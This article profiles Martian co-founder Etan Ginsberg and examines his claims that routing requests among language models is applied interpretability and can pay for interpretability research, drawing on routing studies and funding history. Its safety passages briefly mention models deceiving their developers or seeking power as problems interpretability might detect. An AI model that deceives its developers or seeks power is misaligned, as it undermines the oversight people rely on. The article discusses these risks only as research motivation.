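# Etan Ginsberg of Martian on model routing as applied interpretability

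## Who Etan Ginsberg is and what Martian does

Etan Ginsberg co-founded Martian, a San Francisco company, with Shriyash Upadhyay, whom he met at the University of Pennsylvania in 2020. Martian sells a model router, software that chooses which of several language models should answer each request. Ginsberg and Upadhyay present the router as a commercial use of interpretability, the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. They also argue that a company that makes its money from routing has a financial reason to fund interpretability research.

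### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Martian measured its router against GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in March 2023. Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A neural network is a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes language models as "grown, not built" because no programmer writes these steps, and a training program instead adjusts the network's numerical settings until the outputs improve.

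A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read its activations, but may not know what they mean. A customer who uses a closed model such as GPT-4 over the internet sees only the text it returns.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that aims to understand the computational mechanisms inside a network that underlie its capabilities, as described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, you could give ten models the same thousand questions, mark their answers, and build some kind of router from the marks alone. Much of the argument over Martian's claims is about whether its router uses anything more than the models' inputs and outputs.

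### The tutor at Penn

Ginsberg came to routing from education software. He founded two companies before Martian, according to a short first-person biography on FounderLodge's *Martian*, a page that tracks start-up funding. Both earned revenue, and he counts one as a successful exit, which usually means a sale. Martian was less precise in its launch announcement, which the trade site AIwire carried as *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023). The company wrote that its founders "have sold their previous NLP companies" (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language). The two accounts are consistent if "companies" includes one of Upadhyay's.

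At Penn the pair worked with the researcher Chris Callison-Burch and others on software that writes questions for students and helps them with the answers. The ACL Anthology, an index of computational linguistics research, lists four papers under *Etan Ginsberg*, one from 2022 and three from 2023. All four are about education and none deals with interpretability or routing, although the index would not include papers published outside computational linguistics. In the earliest paper, experts accepted 83% of machine-written questions when the model worked from a human-written summary of a textbook passage, against 33% when it worked from the passage itself. In another, GPT-3 models that could write code while solving school mathematics problems reached 77.7% cumulative accuracy on tutoring steps, against 48.7% for models that could write only ordinary language.

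In Mike Vizard's *AI Leadership Insights* interview for Techstrong.ai, Ginsberg said the Penn software included "the first tutors powered by LLMs" and dated it to 2020. Upadhyay, Ginsberg and Callison-Burch (2023) presented the best documented version, a tool named Learn, in *Learn With Martian* at a conference that May. An instructor uploads a textbook, lecture notes or recordings, and language models draft questions from them. The drafts are often poor, so Learn produces far more than the course needs (200, say, for an assignment of 20) and a second model ranks them. Teaching staff then accept, edit or reject the top-ranked questions. Students answer the questions over the term, and Learn brings back earlier material at intervals to help them remember it.

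Ginsberg told the technology site Unite.AI that early experiments showed a gain in student outcomes of 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 marks on an exam, a gain of 0.3 is 3 marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. That would be a respectable result for a weekly quiz tool.

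Ginsberg gave this figure himself, but it probably comes from a published trial. In Penn's introductory course on artificial intelligence, Upadhyay and colleagues had one section of about 300 students take weekly reading quizzes on Learn, while a second section of similar size kept the traditional quizzes. Exam scores were 0.29 standard deviations higher in the Learn section. Of the students who used both kinds of quiz, 83% preferred Learn.

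It is less clear how far to trust the 0.29. With 300 students on each side, chance differences in which students were in which section would typically move the gap by about 0.08, so chance is a weak explanation. A difference between the sections themselves is a better explanation. The researchers assigned whole sections at random, which amounts to a single coin toss, and the section with traditional quizzes was taught entirely online, while students in the Learn section could also attend in person. The researchers acknowledged this confounder and added that they had no reason to expect a gap based on exam scores from earlier semesters.

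It is also unclear what produced the gain. Only the Learn students saw old material again at intervals, a technique much older than language models. The paper cites a review of 63 studies that put the technique's average effect at 0.46 standard deviations. Teaching assistants also wrote some of the questions. The trial provides decent evidence that the package helped, but hardly any that the language models in it did.

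### From tutor to router

Learn's use of several models is more relevant to what came later. GPT-3, its code-writing relative, Codex, and a version of Google's T5 generated questions. BERT, an older and smaller Google model, summarised the source material and ranked the drafts. Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe a mechanism for choosing between the question-writing models for each question, so Learn had no router in the later sense. But anyone who builds a system like this has to decide which model does which job, and decide again whenever a better model appears.

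Ginsberg told Vizard that while building the tutors, he and Upadhyay noticed that different models had different strengths and weaknesses, and that performance and cost varied dramatically between them. He told Unite.AI that the early applications had exposed the problems of choosing models, fine-tuning them (training them further on a narrower set of examples) and understanding them. A router addresses the problem of choosing models. The founders claim that choosing well requires progress on understanding them.

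In a joint 2024 interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley, the founders said their research on using several models in production systems began in 2020, when by their account only OpenAI and Google were building LLMs. The 2020 date rests on their word, but the Learn paper confirms that they had a working system of several models by the spring of 2023.

Martian first showed its router publicly on 26 March 2023, less than two weeks after the release of GPT-4, in a video demonstration of a tool that takes in a prompt and sends it to the best model. Cerebral Valley calls it the first public model router. The founders make a broader claim, "We invented model routing", in FinSMEs' *Martian, Joint Interview with Co-CEOs Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay* (2023). These claims are hard to check, and the case for the router does not depend on them.

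The company launched formally on 15 November 2023, with $9 million from investors, and opened a beta version to developers in December. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *NEA Leads Funding of Startup That Helps Customers Cut AI Costs* (2023) that the company had five people.

### What the router does

A customer's software sends its requests to Martian instead of to one model. For each request, the router estimates how well the available models would do and what each would cost, then forwards the request to the one that offers the best result for the price. Customers can set a ceiling on cost. Smaller customers go through Martian's servers, but Ginsberg told Vizard that the company would install the router in a large customer's private cloud. According to Accenture's announcement of its investment in Martian (2024), the router sends the prompt elsewhere if a model or its provider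 becomes unavailable.

When Ginsberg began selling the router, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, and up to 900 times as much as DeciCoder, a small open model for writing code. He compared the router to a manager who would not give a finance employee a human resources task.

On an earlier version of its home page, Martian explained the gain in quality by comparing models to students in a classroom. Five students who each get only 20% of the questions right could together pass 90%, provided that their correct answers do not overlap and that somebody knows whom to ask. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the first condition. If each student's successes were random and independent of the others', at least one of the five would know the answer to about 67% of the questions. That is also what a hypothetical perfect router would score if it always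 picked a model that will succeed, whenever there is one. Real models probably overlap more than that, since a question that is easy for one tends to be easy for the rest, and a real router has to guess which model to ask.

Martian attributes the router's skill to model mapping, its name for a method of turning a model into a form that people can interpret and that predicts the model's performance. Ginsberg also told Vizard that a company that wants users to stay longer in its app could send Martian the length of each session, and Martian would use those figures as a reward signal to tune a custom router. This kind of tuning is a black-box method, so it can work well without anyone learning about the inside of a model.

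Other firms now sell routing too. By late 2024, IBM Research had presented its own router in *An air traffic controller for LLMs*, which refers to Martian as one of several start-ups in the field. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a more recent survey for software developers, lists routing products from Factory, Not Diamond, Vercel, Augment Code, Morph and Weave.

### The larger aim and the name

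Martian's router was part of a larger plan. In the FounderLodge biography, Ginsberg says, "I'm developing a safer alternative to the transformer architecture." In an early statement on the same page, the company said it wanted a design as effective as the transformer but completely intelligible, so that its makers could guarantee, for instance, that an AI system would never break the law. Cerebral Valley presented the router as the founders' starting point on that problem.

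Martian has since changed its emphasis. On a later home page, under the heading *Understanding Intelligence*, it presents itself as a team of researchers who left the big AI laboratories to study machine intelligence and who fund that work through products that grow with the world's use of LLMs. The text mentions neither routing nor a replacement for the transformer. The company has also announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research. In February 2026 it launched Code Review Bench, a test of automated code review tools, according to *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* (Eisenkot, 2026), a post on the blog of one of the firms the test ranks.

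The same home page has an unsigned explanation of the company's name. Martian writes that AI models are alien minds that have landed on our planet, and that people need to understand them. The name also refers to a group of twentieth-century Hungarian émigré scientists, including John von Neumann, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller. People called them "the Martians" because nobody could explain so much intelligence coming from one place. Martian says that superhuman intelligence has arrived again and this time needs a better explanation.

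### Whose words are whose

Many of the views attributed to Ginsberg come from joint statements or from the company. For example, the launch-day announcement on AIwire quoted Upadhyay as wanting a theory of machine intelligence "as robust as our theories of logic or calculus", and SiliconANGLE (2023) also attributed the line to Upadhyay. But FinSMEs printed almost the same sentence that day as a joint answer from both founders. The Cerebral Valley interview is even harder to attribute because it opens with one founder recalling a talk "I gave" at Penn, without identifying the speaker.

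| Whose words | Where they appear |
|---|---|
| Ginsberg alone | Quotations in the launch announcement on AIwire (November 2023); *AI Leadership Insights* (about November 2023); the Unite.AI interview; the biography on FounderLodge |
| Both founders, undivided | FinSMEs (November 2023); Cerebral Valley (2024) |
| Upadhyay alone | One quotation in the launch announcement; one in the announcement by Accenture (September 2024) |
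| Martian, unsigned | The text of the launch announcement outside the quotations from founders and investors; the company's home pages |

The most useful source for Ginsberg's own position is his quotation in the launch announcement, where he ties the product to the research. Routing, he said, "is fundamentally about understanding how [the models] work". The Vizard interview is longer and almost entirely about practical matters such as prices, integration and keeping up with new releases. Interpretability does not come up in it.

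Ginsberg's own public statements date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and no later talk, post or interview with him has been found, so his current role is uncertain. FinSMEs and Vizard introduced him as co-CEO in late 2023. Since then Upadhyay has been the visible founder, and he spoke for Martian when Accenture invested. *Code Review Bench*, the benchmark by Zverianskii, Zhang and colleagues, lists six authors, including Upadhyay but not Ginsberg. This is weak evidence that Ginsberg's position has changed, since co-founders often divide the public work.

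## The claim that routing is applied interpretability

Ginsberg starts from the point that a router saves money only if it avoids running most of the models it chooses between, so it has to judge in advance how each would do. In their joint interview with Cerebral Valley, the founders said a router must "predict their performance on a given task without running them". Ginsberg argues that doing this reliably requires knowing what makes a model succeed or fail. He concluded in the launch announcement on AIwire, "The better one understands these models, the more effectively you can route between them." The company went further in the same text and called its system "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

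The first step, from routing to prediction, is nearly right, though IBM Research describes routers that don't use prediction. Some call several models at once and keep the best answer, while "cascading" routers try the cheapest model first and move up until an answer is good enough. Both methods sometimes mean paying for several answers to one request, so prediction is usually cheaper and faster. The step from prediction to understanding is much weaker. An insurer can price the risk of car accidents from claims records without understanding any one driver, and perhaps a router can predict how well models will perform from their past results without understanding how they work.

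### The routing rule and a worked example

A router can trade off quality against price by picking the model with the highest value of *p* − λ*c*, where *p* is the estimated probability of a correct answer, *c* is the cost and λ sets how much cost matters. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with costs scaled from 0 to 1. For example, if an expensive model (cost 1) has a 90% chance of getting a request right and a cheap one (cost 0.1) has an 80% chance, the router picks the expensive model when λ is 0.1 (0.80 to 0.79) and the cheap one when λ is 0.2 (0.78 to 0.70).

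*Scout Before You Route* (2026) has an equivalent rule that may be easier for a business to set. The rule multiplies *p* by the monetary value of a correct answer, then subtracts the expected cost. Cost has to be predicted too, because providers charge by the length of the answer, which isn't known beforehand.

Cost aside, if model A is right on 70% of requests, model B on 60%, and both on 45%, then only A is right on 25%, only B on 15%, and neither on the remaining 15%. A perfect router would be right on 85%.

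The choice of model affects accuracy only in the 40% of cases where exactly one of the two succeeds. A router that picks correctly in a share *q* of those cases scores 45 + 40*q* percent. Always picking A is correct in 25 of the 40, so *q* is 0.625 and the score is 70%. Picking at random would score 65%, which is worse than always picking A. At *q* = 0.8 the router scores 77%, gaining 7 of the 15 points that a perfect router would add.

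Savings are easier to find. On 60% of requests both models succeed or both fail, so the router can use the cheaper one. If B costs a tenth as much as A, a perfect router would use A for only a quarter of requests and cut the bill by 67.5% compared with sending everything to A.

### What Martian has disclosed about model mapping

Martian says it gets these predictions from model mapping. *How The Router Works*, part of Martian's documentation, describes this as converting models "into a new format while preserving the properties we care about". For the router, the property is how well a model will do on a request. The launch announcement gives another example, turning the numbers in a model's matrices into a program that people can read.

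These descriptions differ greatly. A readable program that reproduced what GPT-4 computes would be a major scientific result. A formula that takes in a request and returns "80% likely to succeed" also preserves a property that Martian cares about, but anyone with enough of GPT-4's graded answers can fit one. The documentation's wording covers both. Neither the documentation, the launch announcement nor the interview includes a worked example of a converted model, so readers can't tell from these sources which kind of map the router used.

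Martian has also explained the idea through category theory, a branch of mathematics. Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, a summary of a Martian blog post, describes using functors to turn neural networks into transparent, verifiable programs. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and arrows can be chained. A functor translates one category into another and preserves the chaining, so *F*(*g* after *f*) equals *F*(*g*) after *F*(*f*). Logarithms have a similar property, since the log of a product equals the sum of the logs. In a network, the arrows would presumably be steps of the computation. A functor would translate each step into a piece of program, and running the pieces in order would give the same result as running the network.

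This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a functor can satisfy it by sending every object to a single object and every arrow to "do nothing", which loses all information about the network. A useful translation must also keep the distinctions that matter and be readable to people. Category theory provides a precise way to state the first requirement, but it doesn't provide a way to find the translation and doesn't address readability.

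Martian uses it because of scale. According to Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, the company argues that researchers can't inspect ever larger models by hand, and proposes automatic maps built from relationships in the data instead of details of the model's internals. Its example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have one clear meaning. The example is awkward because a sparse autoencoder learns from activations, so it only works on a model whose activations you can read.

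### Readable programs and a new design

The founders' long-term aim is to make AI models as open to inspection as ordinary software. In the Cerebral Valley interview they asked readers to imagine a sorting program that sometimes fails and whose code they can't see. You could rephrase its inputs or patch particular mistakes in its outputs, but you couldn't debug it or prove anything about it. Engineers have the same problem with transformers. If they could turn a transformer into readable code, they could fix a fault at its source, test the parts separately and formally verify important properties.

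A researcher named Ben, who had left his PhD at the University of Pennsylvania to join Martian, was working on ways to extract features and algorithms from transformers. The founders expected this to improve routing in the short term and eventually to let them "decompile transformers into fully transparent code". The company's more ambitious aim is to replace the transformer. This is a different engineering problem because decompiling tries to recover what a trained model does, while a new design has to stay readable during training and still perform as well as a transformer. Martian's 2026 home page lists work on explanation (feature geometry, long-horizon interpretability and the mathematics of what models learn) but gives no result on either project.

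A program that reproduced all of a model's behaviour might cost about as much to run as the model, in which case a router that had to run it would save nothing. A router needs only a small summary that discards almost everything except the likely outcome. Research towards full transparency could produce such summaries along the way, but so could much shallower work.

### Martian's scores against GPT-4

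Martian's published performance figures are company claims from 2023 and 2024. At launch, Ginsberg said the router had outperformed GPT-4 on openai/evals, OpenAI's suite of model tests, by routing between several models. Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, which summarises the company's launch post, reports that the router did so on 91.8% of the tasks and cut costs by an average of 20%. A month later Martian was advertising savings of up to 98%. In 2024 the founders said that on a customer task, answering questions from stored business data, GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time, while the router reached 95% at one-eightieth of the cost.

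The last two figures are a maximum and a single chosen case, so the 20% average is a better guide to what a typical customer might have saved. All the figures compare the router with a model that is now several generations old. Newer scores are hard to find, and the company's 2026 home page has none. In October, LLM Reference's directory entry *Router profile* (2026) still listed a Martian gateway to about 200 models.

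Beating GPT-4 is also weak evidence of how the router made its predictions. IBM trained its router only on benchmark results, and it too slightly outperformed GPT-4, while saving 5 cents per query.

### Predicting from past scores

IBM Research ran that comparison on *RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark that Martian launched and Upadhyay co-wrote. It contains eleven models' answers to questions from eight datasets, with quality scores, so a developer can train and test a router without calling any models. The experiments showed that some earlier routers performed poorly on complex tasks and with newer models, while simple routing did very well in a few areas. RouterBench is now mainly of historical interest, but it is relevant here because Martian's own benchmark provides everything a black-box router needs.

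IBM's method uses the same kind of record to find which models did well on similar questions, then sends the new request to one of them. Commercial routers can work this way too. When Martian launched, the analyst Andy Thurai told SiliconANGLE that many enterprises had already built in-house models that chose an LLM based on the nature of the request. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* that Martian's competitor Not Diamond predicts the best model from the complexity of the request, the conversation's history and other signals.

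Black-box routing does have a ceiling, and so far it is low. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on more than 400,000 records from 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers that the paper's conclusion doesn't name, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All were far below a perfect router, mainly because they failed to pick a model in the pool that could have answered correctly. This helps Ginsberg's case because it shows that better prediction would improve routing a lot, but it doesn't show that the improvement has to come from looking inside the models.

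A router can also be interpretable without revealing anything about the models it chooses between. In *Routesplain*, Štorek, Upadhyay (Vikas Upadhyay of Oracle, not Martian's co-founder) and colleagues (2025) built a router for software work and tested it on eight tasks with 16 models and 38,685 examples. Routesplain first labels each request with concepts such as the task, the programming language and the complexity, then chooses a model from those labels alone. An engineer can read the labels, correct one and see the choice change. When the researchers changed only the programming language, the combined probability of choosing one of the three models best at the new language rose by 37 percentage points.

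Routesplain matched a comparable black-box router at most cost settings, so using readable labels caused little or no loss of accuracy. The labels also made it possible to identify the bottleneck, which was predicting complexity. Giving the router the true complexity of each request raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, from 62.3% to 66.3% when cost didn't matter, while correcting the other labels hardly helped. But "complexity" here means the share of the 16 models that failed on the request, so the true label already reveals part of what the router is trying to predict. Routesplain's explanations cover the request and the routing decision, but not how the models work internally.

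### Predicting from activations

Better evidence for Ginsberg comes from studies of a model's activations before it starts to answer. Before a transformer produces the first word of its reply, it processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded activations at the end of this stage and trained a linear probe on them. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to make the total high for questions the model got right and low for those it got wrong.

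They tested the probes on mathematics and coding questions, then used them to route between five options: two small reasoning and mathematics models, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a much harder set with only 30 questions, it matched the best option's 93.3%. The paper reports a 37% saving there, but its dollar figures ($1.15 against $1.75) give 34%.

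The probes also picked up information specific to each model. On competition problems that students had also taken, the probes predicted the model's failures better than difficulty scores based on the students' results. This is close to what Ginsberg's argument requires, which is information inside the model about whether it will succeed, available before it runs in full.

However, the signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where random guessing scores 0.5. On the mathematics questions, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, even as the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76. A simple predictor that used only the words of the question fell from 0.68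 to 0.58, so activations were still the better predictor. But long reasoning is now normal for the strongest models, which are also the expensive ones that customers most want to avoid using unnecessarily.

### The problem of closed models

Lugoloobi and colleagues could do this because they ran every model themselves. Martian often can't, since a closed model's API, the interface other programs use to call it, doesn't expose activations. Yet the founders told Cerebral Valley they had seen large gains from routing among only the models available from OpenAI and Anthropic. That router presumably worked without access to the models' activations.

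Martian's best reply is that a router may be able to use another model's activations instead of the target model's. In its category-theory posts, Martian seems to lean towards this view by favouring relationships in data over model internals. The strongest evidence for it comes from Nvidia. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) had an open model (the encoder) read each question and recorded its activations during prefill. They then trained a small neural network to predict from those activations whether each target model, open or closed, would answer correctly. Reading the questions this way added less than 1% to the cost of the routed answers.

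On a pool of eleven large models, the activation router averaged an AUC of 0.856, against 0.804 for the best router that used only the question's text. The table shows the accuracy of each kind of router on questions held back from training. The text-based column shows the best of the five designs that Varshney and colleagues compared.

| Pool | Best single model | Text-based router | Activation router | Perfect router |
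|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.4% |

On the large models, the activation router closed 45.6% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router, and the text-based router closed 34.8%. In the example of models A and B, the same fractions would give scores of about 76.8% and 75.2%. The activation router's advantage nearly disappeared in the mixed pool, which included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every model in that pool answered more than half of the questions correctly, which left less for any router to gain. The activation router still reduced costs more, saving 29.3% relative to the most expensive model, compared with 16.4% for the text-based router.

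A router can therefore use activations even when its targets are closed, so the practical objection fails. But this reply weakens the original claim considerably. The activations come from the encoder and represent the question. Everything the router learns about Claude or GPT-5 comes from their scores on earlier questions, so it treats those models as black boxes. Varshney and colleagues even found that, for open targets, a different model's activations often predicted success better than the target's own. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that good routing depends on looking inside the target model.

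Most of the text-based routers also relied on a neural network, because they used an embedding, a list of numbers that a network produces to represent the meaning of a text. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) treats activations as another kind of embedding, taking 3,584 numbers from a middle-to-late layer of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Simple classifiers using those numbers could compete with more complicated routers. On this view, activation-based routing is mostly a better way to describe the request. Interpretability research could still improve it by finding which layers and features carry the useful information, but that is a narrower claim than Ginsberg's.

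### Predicting from known mechanisms

A router would be applied mechanistic interpretability in the full sense if it used knowledge of how a model computes its answers. Suppose researchers had traced how a model adds long numbers and found that the procedure drops a carry after twelve digits. A router could then send longer sums to another model without anyone having seen the first one fail. Martian draws the relevant distinction on its home page: "It's theory that separates prediction from understanding." The routers in these studies make predictions without such a theory.

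Theory would be most useful for requests unlike anything in the router's records. Varshney and colleagues tested a case of this by training routers without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and then routing those questions. Accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with the full training data. The activation router's AUC was 0.64, better than the text-based routers' 0.55 or less, but not good. Knowing why a model fails might help here, but the Nvidia team says its results are correlational and identify no causal mechanism, so they can't show whether it would.

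## The claim that interpretability can pay for itself

Ginsberg and Upadhyay claim that a company that sells routing has a commercial reason to study how models work, and that the large AI companies lack one. This is a stronger claim than that routing could fund interpretability, which could be true even if the router made little use of the research. They made the case in their 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley, where they judged a problem by its "value above replacement". A hot dog stand helps with hunger, which is an important problem, but if you don't open one, someone else probably will. They said that nobody else will solve interpretability effectively.

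### The founders' view of AI risk

The founders described two views in Silicon Valley about the most important problem of our time. One is that AI will kill everyone. The other is that humanity needs AI to solve its most pressing problems, and fear of AI will get in the way. The founders think understanding models would help in either case. If the models are dangerous, people need to know how they work to make them safe and prove it. If the models are safe, the same proof would remove a fear that comes from not understanding them. An early company statement on FounderLodge gives "this AI will not end humanity" as an example of the guarantee Martian hoped for.

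This makes interpretability valuable whichever view is right, but it assumes that understanding leads to a guarantee. Researchers might understand a model well and still be unable to prove anything about what it will do in a new situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a weaker goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

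### The incentive argument

The founders argue that companies spend most of their research money on improving what they sell. The largest AI companies sell capability, so most of the billions they raise goes into training stronger models. Martian sells routing, which the founders say improves as the company understands models better. Better understanding should therefore bring in more customers, whose money would pay for more research. "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this," they told Cerebral Valley. After several safety researchers left OpenAI, Martian repeated the argument in a blog post, *AI Safety vs Capitalism*, which blamed competitive pressure for putting capability ahead of safety.

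A routing company has a real but limited incentive to fund interpretability. It has reason to do so only while the research improves the router more than the same money spent elsewhere, for example on collecting more graded answers. It also has reason to favor research that helps predict whether a model will answer a customer's request correctly. A router could be excellent without anyone at the company knowing whether the model would deceive its developers. The founders' safety argument also depends on research into that question, which routing revenue doesn't obviously reward.

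Routing might also speed up the race that the founders criticise. If it makes AI cheaper and more useful, people will buy more AI, and some of that money will go to the companies training the strongest models. The founders hope routing will instead encourage "smaller, specialized tool AIs instead of a single homogenous model". They said that the maker of a model that is better in some niche now has to publicise it heavily, but with a successful router could plug it in and earn money whenever it was the best choice. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) also describes routing as threatening to turn models into interchangeable commodities. Commoditisation would leave the big laboratories with less money for training, but it's hard to say whether this would outweigh the growth in demand.

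### Why the founders expected routing to grow

The claim matters only if the business is large. The founders expected companies to use many models, partly to avoid depending on one supplier and to balance privacy against performance. They also thought that general training data would run out, and that companies would then use their own data to train models with different strengths. Every new model needs testing, legal approval and integration, and Martian offered to take over that work.

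The founders cited Jevons paradox to argue that falling prices need not make a cost-saving product less valuable. The paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power had more uses. For a router, the argument depends on total spending rising as prices fall. If the price of a model's output halves, spending rises by 50% if use triples but falls by 25% if use grows by only half.

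So far the founders have been right about this. Goldman reported in August 2026 that long-running coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, had left companies with large, unexpected bills. In a study she cites, 62% of organisations said that a surprise AI expense had materially changed a business decision in the past year. A third of those organisations had imposed emergency spending freezes.

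The founders also argued that agents would make quality more important, because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A router that raised the success rate of each step to 99.5% would increase that to about 61%, so small improvements could be worth a lot.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. An agent that caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors would finish about 90% of the time without a router. Agents that work for hours must already recover from many of their mistakes. Routing in the middle of a task can also go wrong. The chief executive of Martian's competitor Not Diamond told Goldman that a badly chosen small model can be expensive, because it may take longer to do the same work.

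### Who else funds interpretability

Taken literally, the claim that nobody else would do this work was false when the founders made it. In his essay, Amodei traces mechanistic interpretability from Chris Olah's research at Google and then OpenAI to Anthropic, which made it central to its direction from the start and was publishing on language models by 2021. Anthropic later identified more than 30 million features, or human-readable concepts, inside one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Martian once said it was alone in the field, but it now says on its 2026 home page that its team has "developed Anthropic's interpretability efforts". It presents this as experience its researchers gained before leaving the big laboratories.

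Amodei also gives a commercial reason for a company that sells capability to fund interpretability. Some customers need explanations, such as lenders, who are legally required to explain mortgage decisions. This can rule out a model that nobody can see inside. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in such industries, and Amodei told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. Interpretability can therefore improve an AI laboratory's core product as well as a router.

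A softer version of the founders' claim holds up better. Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI should give their interpretability efforts more resources, which is roughly what the incentive argument predicts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Martian's old aim of converting a whole transformer into readable code is much closer to the work the team moved away from. That kind of research may still be underfunded, even though interpretability as a whole has several wealthy backers.

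Goodfire is the clearest counterexample to the idea that routing is the way to fund interpretability. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024 to work on interpretability itself, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. It raised $7 million that August. Anthropic joined its next round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025). In early 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath. The three rounds total $207 million, 23 times the $9 million Martian announced in 2023.

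Customers may not share investors' expectations, but Goodfire does have customers. It began by charging developers $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) to use Ember, a tool for finding and adjusting features inside open models. By 2026 Balsam was describing deals that start in the seven figures, with clients in the life sciences, finance, government and other industries. Goodfire helps them understand their models, adapts the models to their needs, and adds safeguards that work while the models run.

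But Balsam also said that much of the adaptation still uses more traditional training techniques, so even at Goodfire it is hard to know how much of the income comes from interpretability.

In the interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, also raised a problem with paying for science this way. He pointed out that a technique worth tens of millions of dollars might fit in three sentences, so a competitor could copy it as soon as it was published. McGrath said that Goodfire was holding back some details, partly for safety and partly for commercial reasons. Martian would face the same choice, because publishing a discovery that gave its router a lead would help the field but make the discovery less valuable to the company.

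### Martian's money and partners

Martian raised its $9 million in a seed round, usually a start-up's first substantial investment. Prosus' *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023), a copy of the launch announcement on an investor's website, lists NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst as backers but doesn't name a lead investor. The Information reported that NEA and Prosus Ventures led the round together, while Maginative's *Martian Emerges from Stealth with $9M Seed Funding* says that NEA led it.

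The announcement's headline advertised an interpretability breakthrough, but the three investors it quotes talked about other things. Aaron Jacobson of NEA was concerned that AI was too unwieldy and expensive for businesses. Javier Valverde of Prosus Ventures said that developers increasingly struggled to choose between models, and Quentin Clark of General Catalyst mentioned cost, performance and governance. They publicly backed a tool for using many models, though they may have discussed interpretability in private.

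The consulting firm Accenture invested in Martian through its venture arm in September 2024, on undisclosed terms. It planned to build Martian's router into its "switchboard", a service that lets clients test, deploy and control combinations of language models. Upadhyay said that most businesses building AI applications found the output too inaccurate for real use, and that the integration would substantially improve it. The announcement covers cost, accuracy and reliability but does not mention interpretability.

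Martian launched a compliance tool, Airlock, in connection with the partnership. According to Plushcap's summary of the company's blog post, Martian designed it to automate the legal and safety checks that often delay a business's adoption of a new model. Of Martian's early products, Airlock comes closest to selling assurance about models, although the summary doesn't connect it to interpretability either.

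It is unclear whether Martian has raised money since then. In its announcement ten months after the seed round, Accenture still gave Martian's backing as $9 million. Cerebral Valley reported in 2024 that developers at more than 300 companies, "from Amazon to Zapier", used Martian, and a January 2026 copy of the company's home page has the same 300+ figure. Martian was still selling its router on performance and cost on that page. The figure counts companies where developers use the software, so each could have a company-wide contract or just one engineer trying it out.

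### What customers pay for

Customers want savings. The routing products in The Pragmatic Engineer's 2026 survey advertise cost reductions of about 20% to 30%, and the head of one vendor, Factory, said he had met practically every bank CEO because they wanted "a layer to control spend". Martian appears in neither the survey nor Goldman's article on the market.

Customers also want to be able to change suppliers. Goldman reported that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers worry about relying on one provider, including a Fortune 500 technology chief who learned late on a Friday that an important model might be gone by Monday. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, describes a growing group of routing firms that offer lower costs and less dependence on any one model maker.

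None of this refutes the founders. People buy medicine to get better, and their money still funds biochemistry. Martian's customers can likewise fund interpretability without caring about it, as long as it gives the router an advantage they will pay for. But competitors are selling similar savings without interpretability, and the evidence so far suggests that black-box methods can do most of what a router needs to do.

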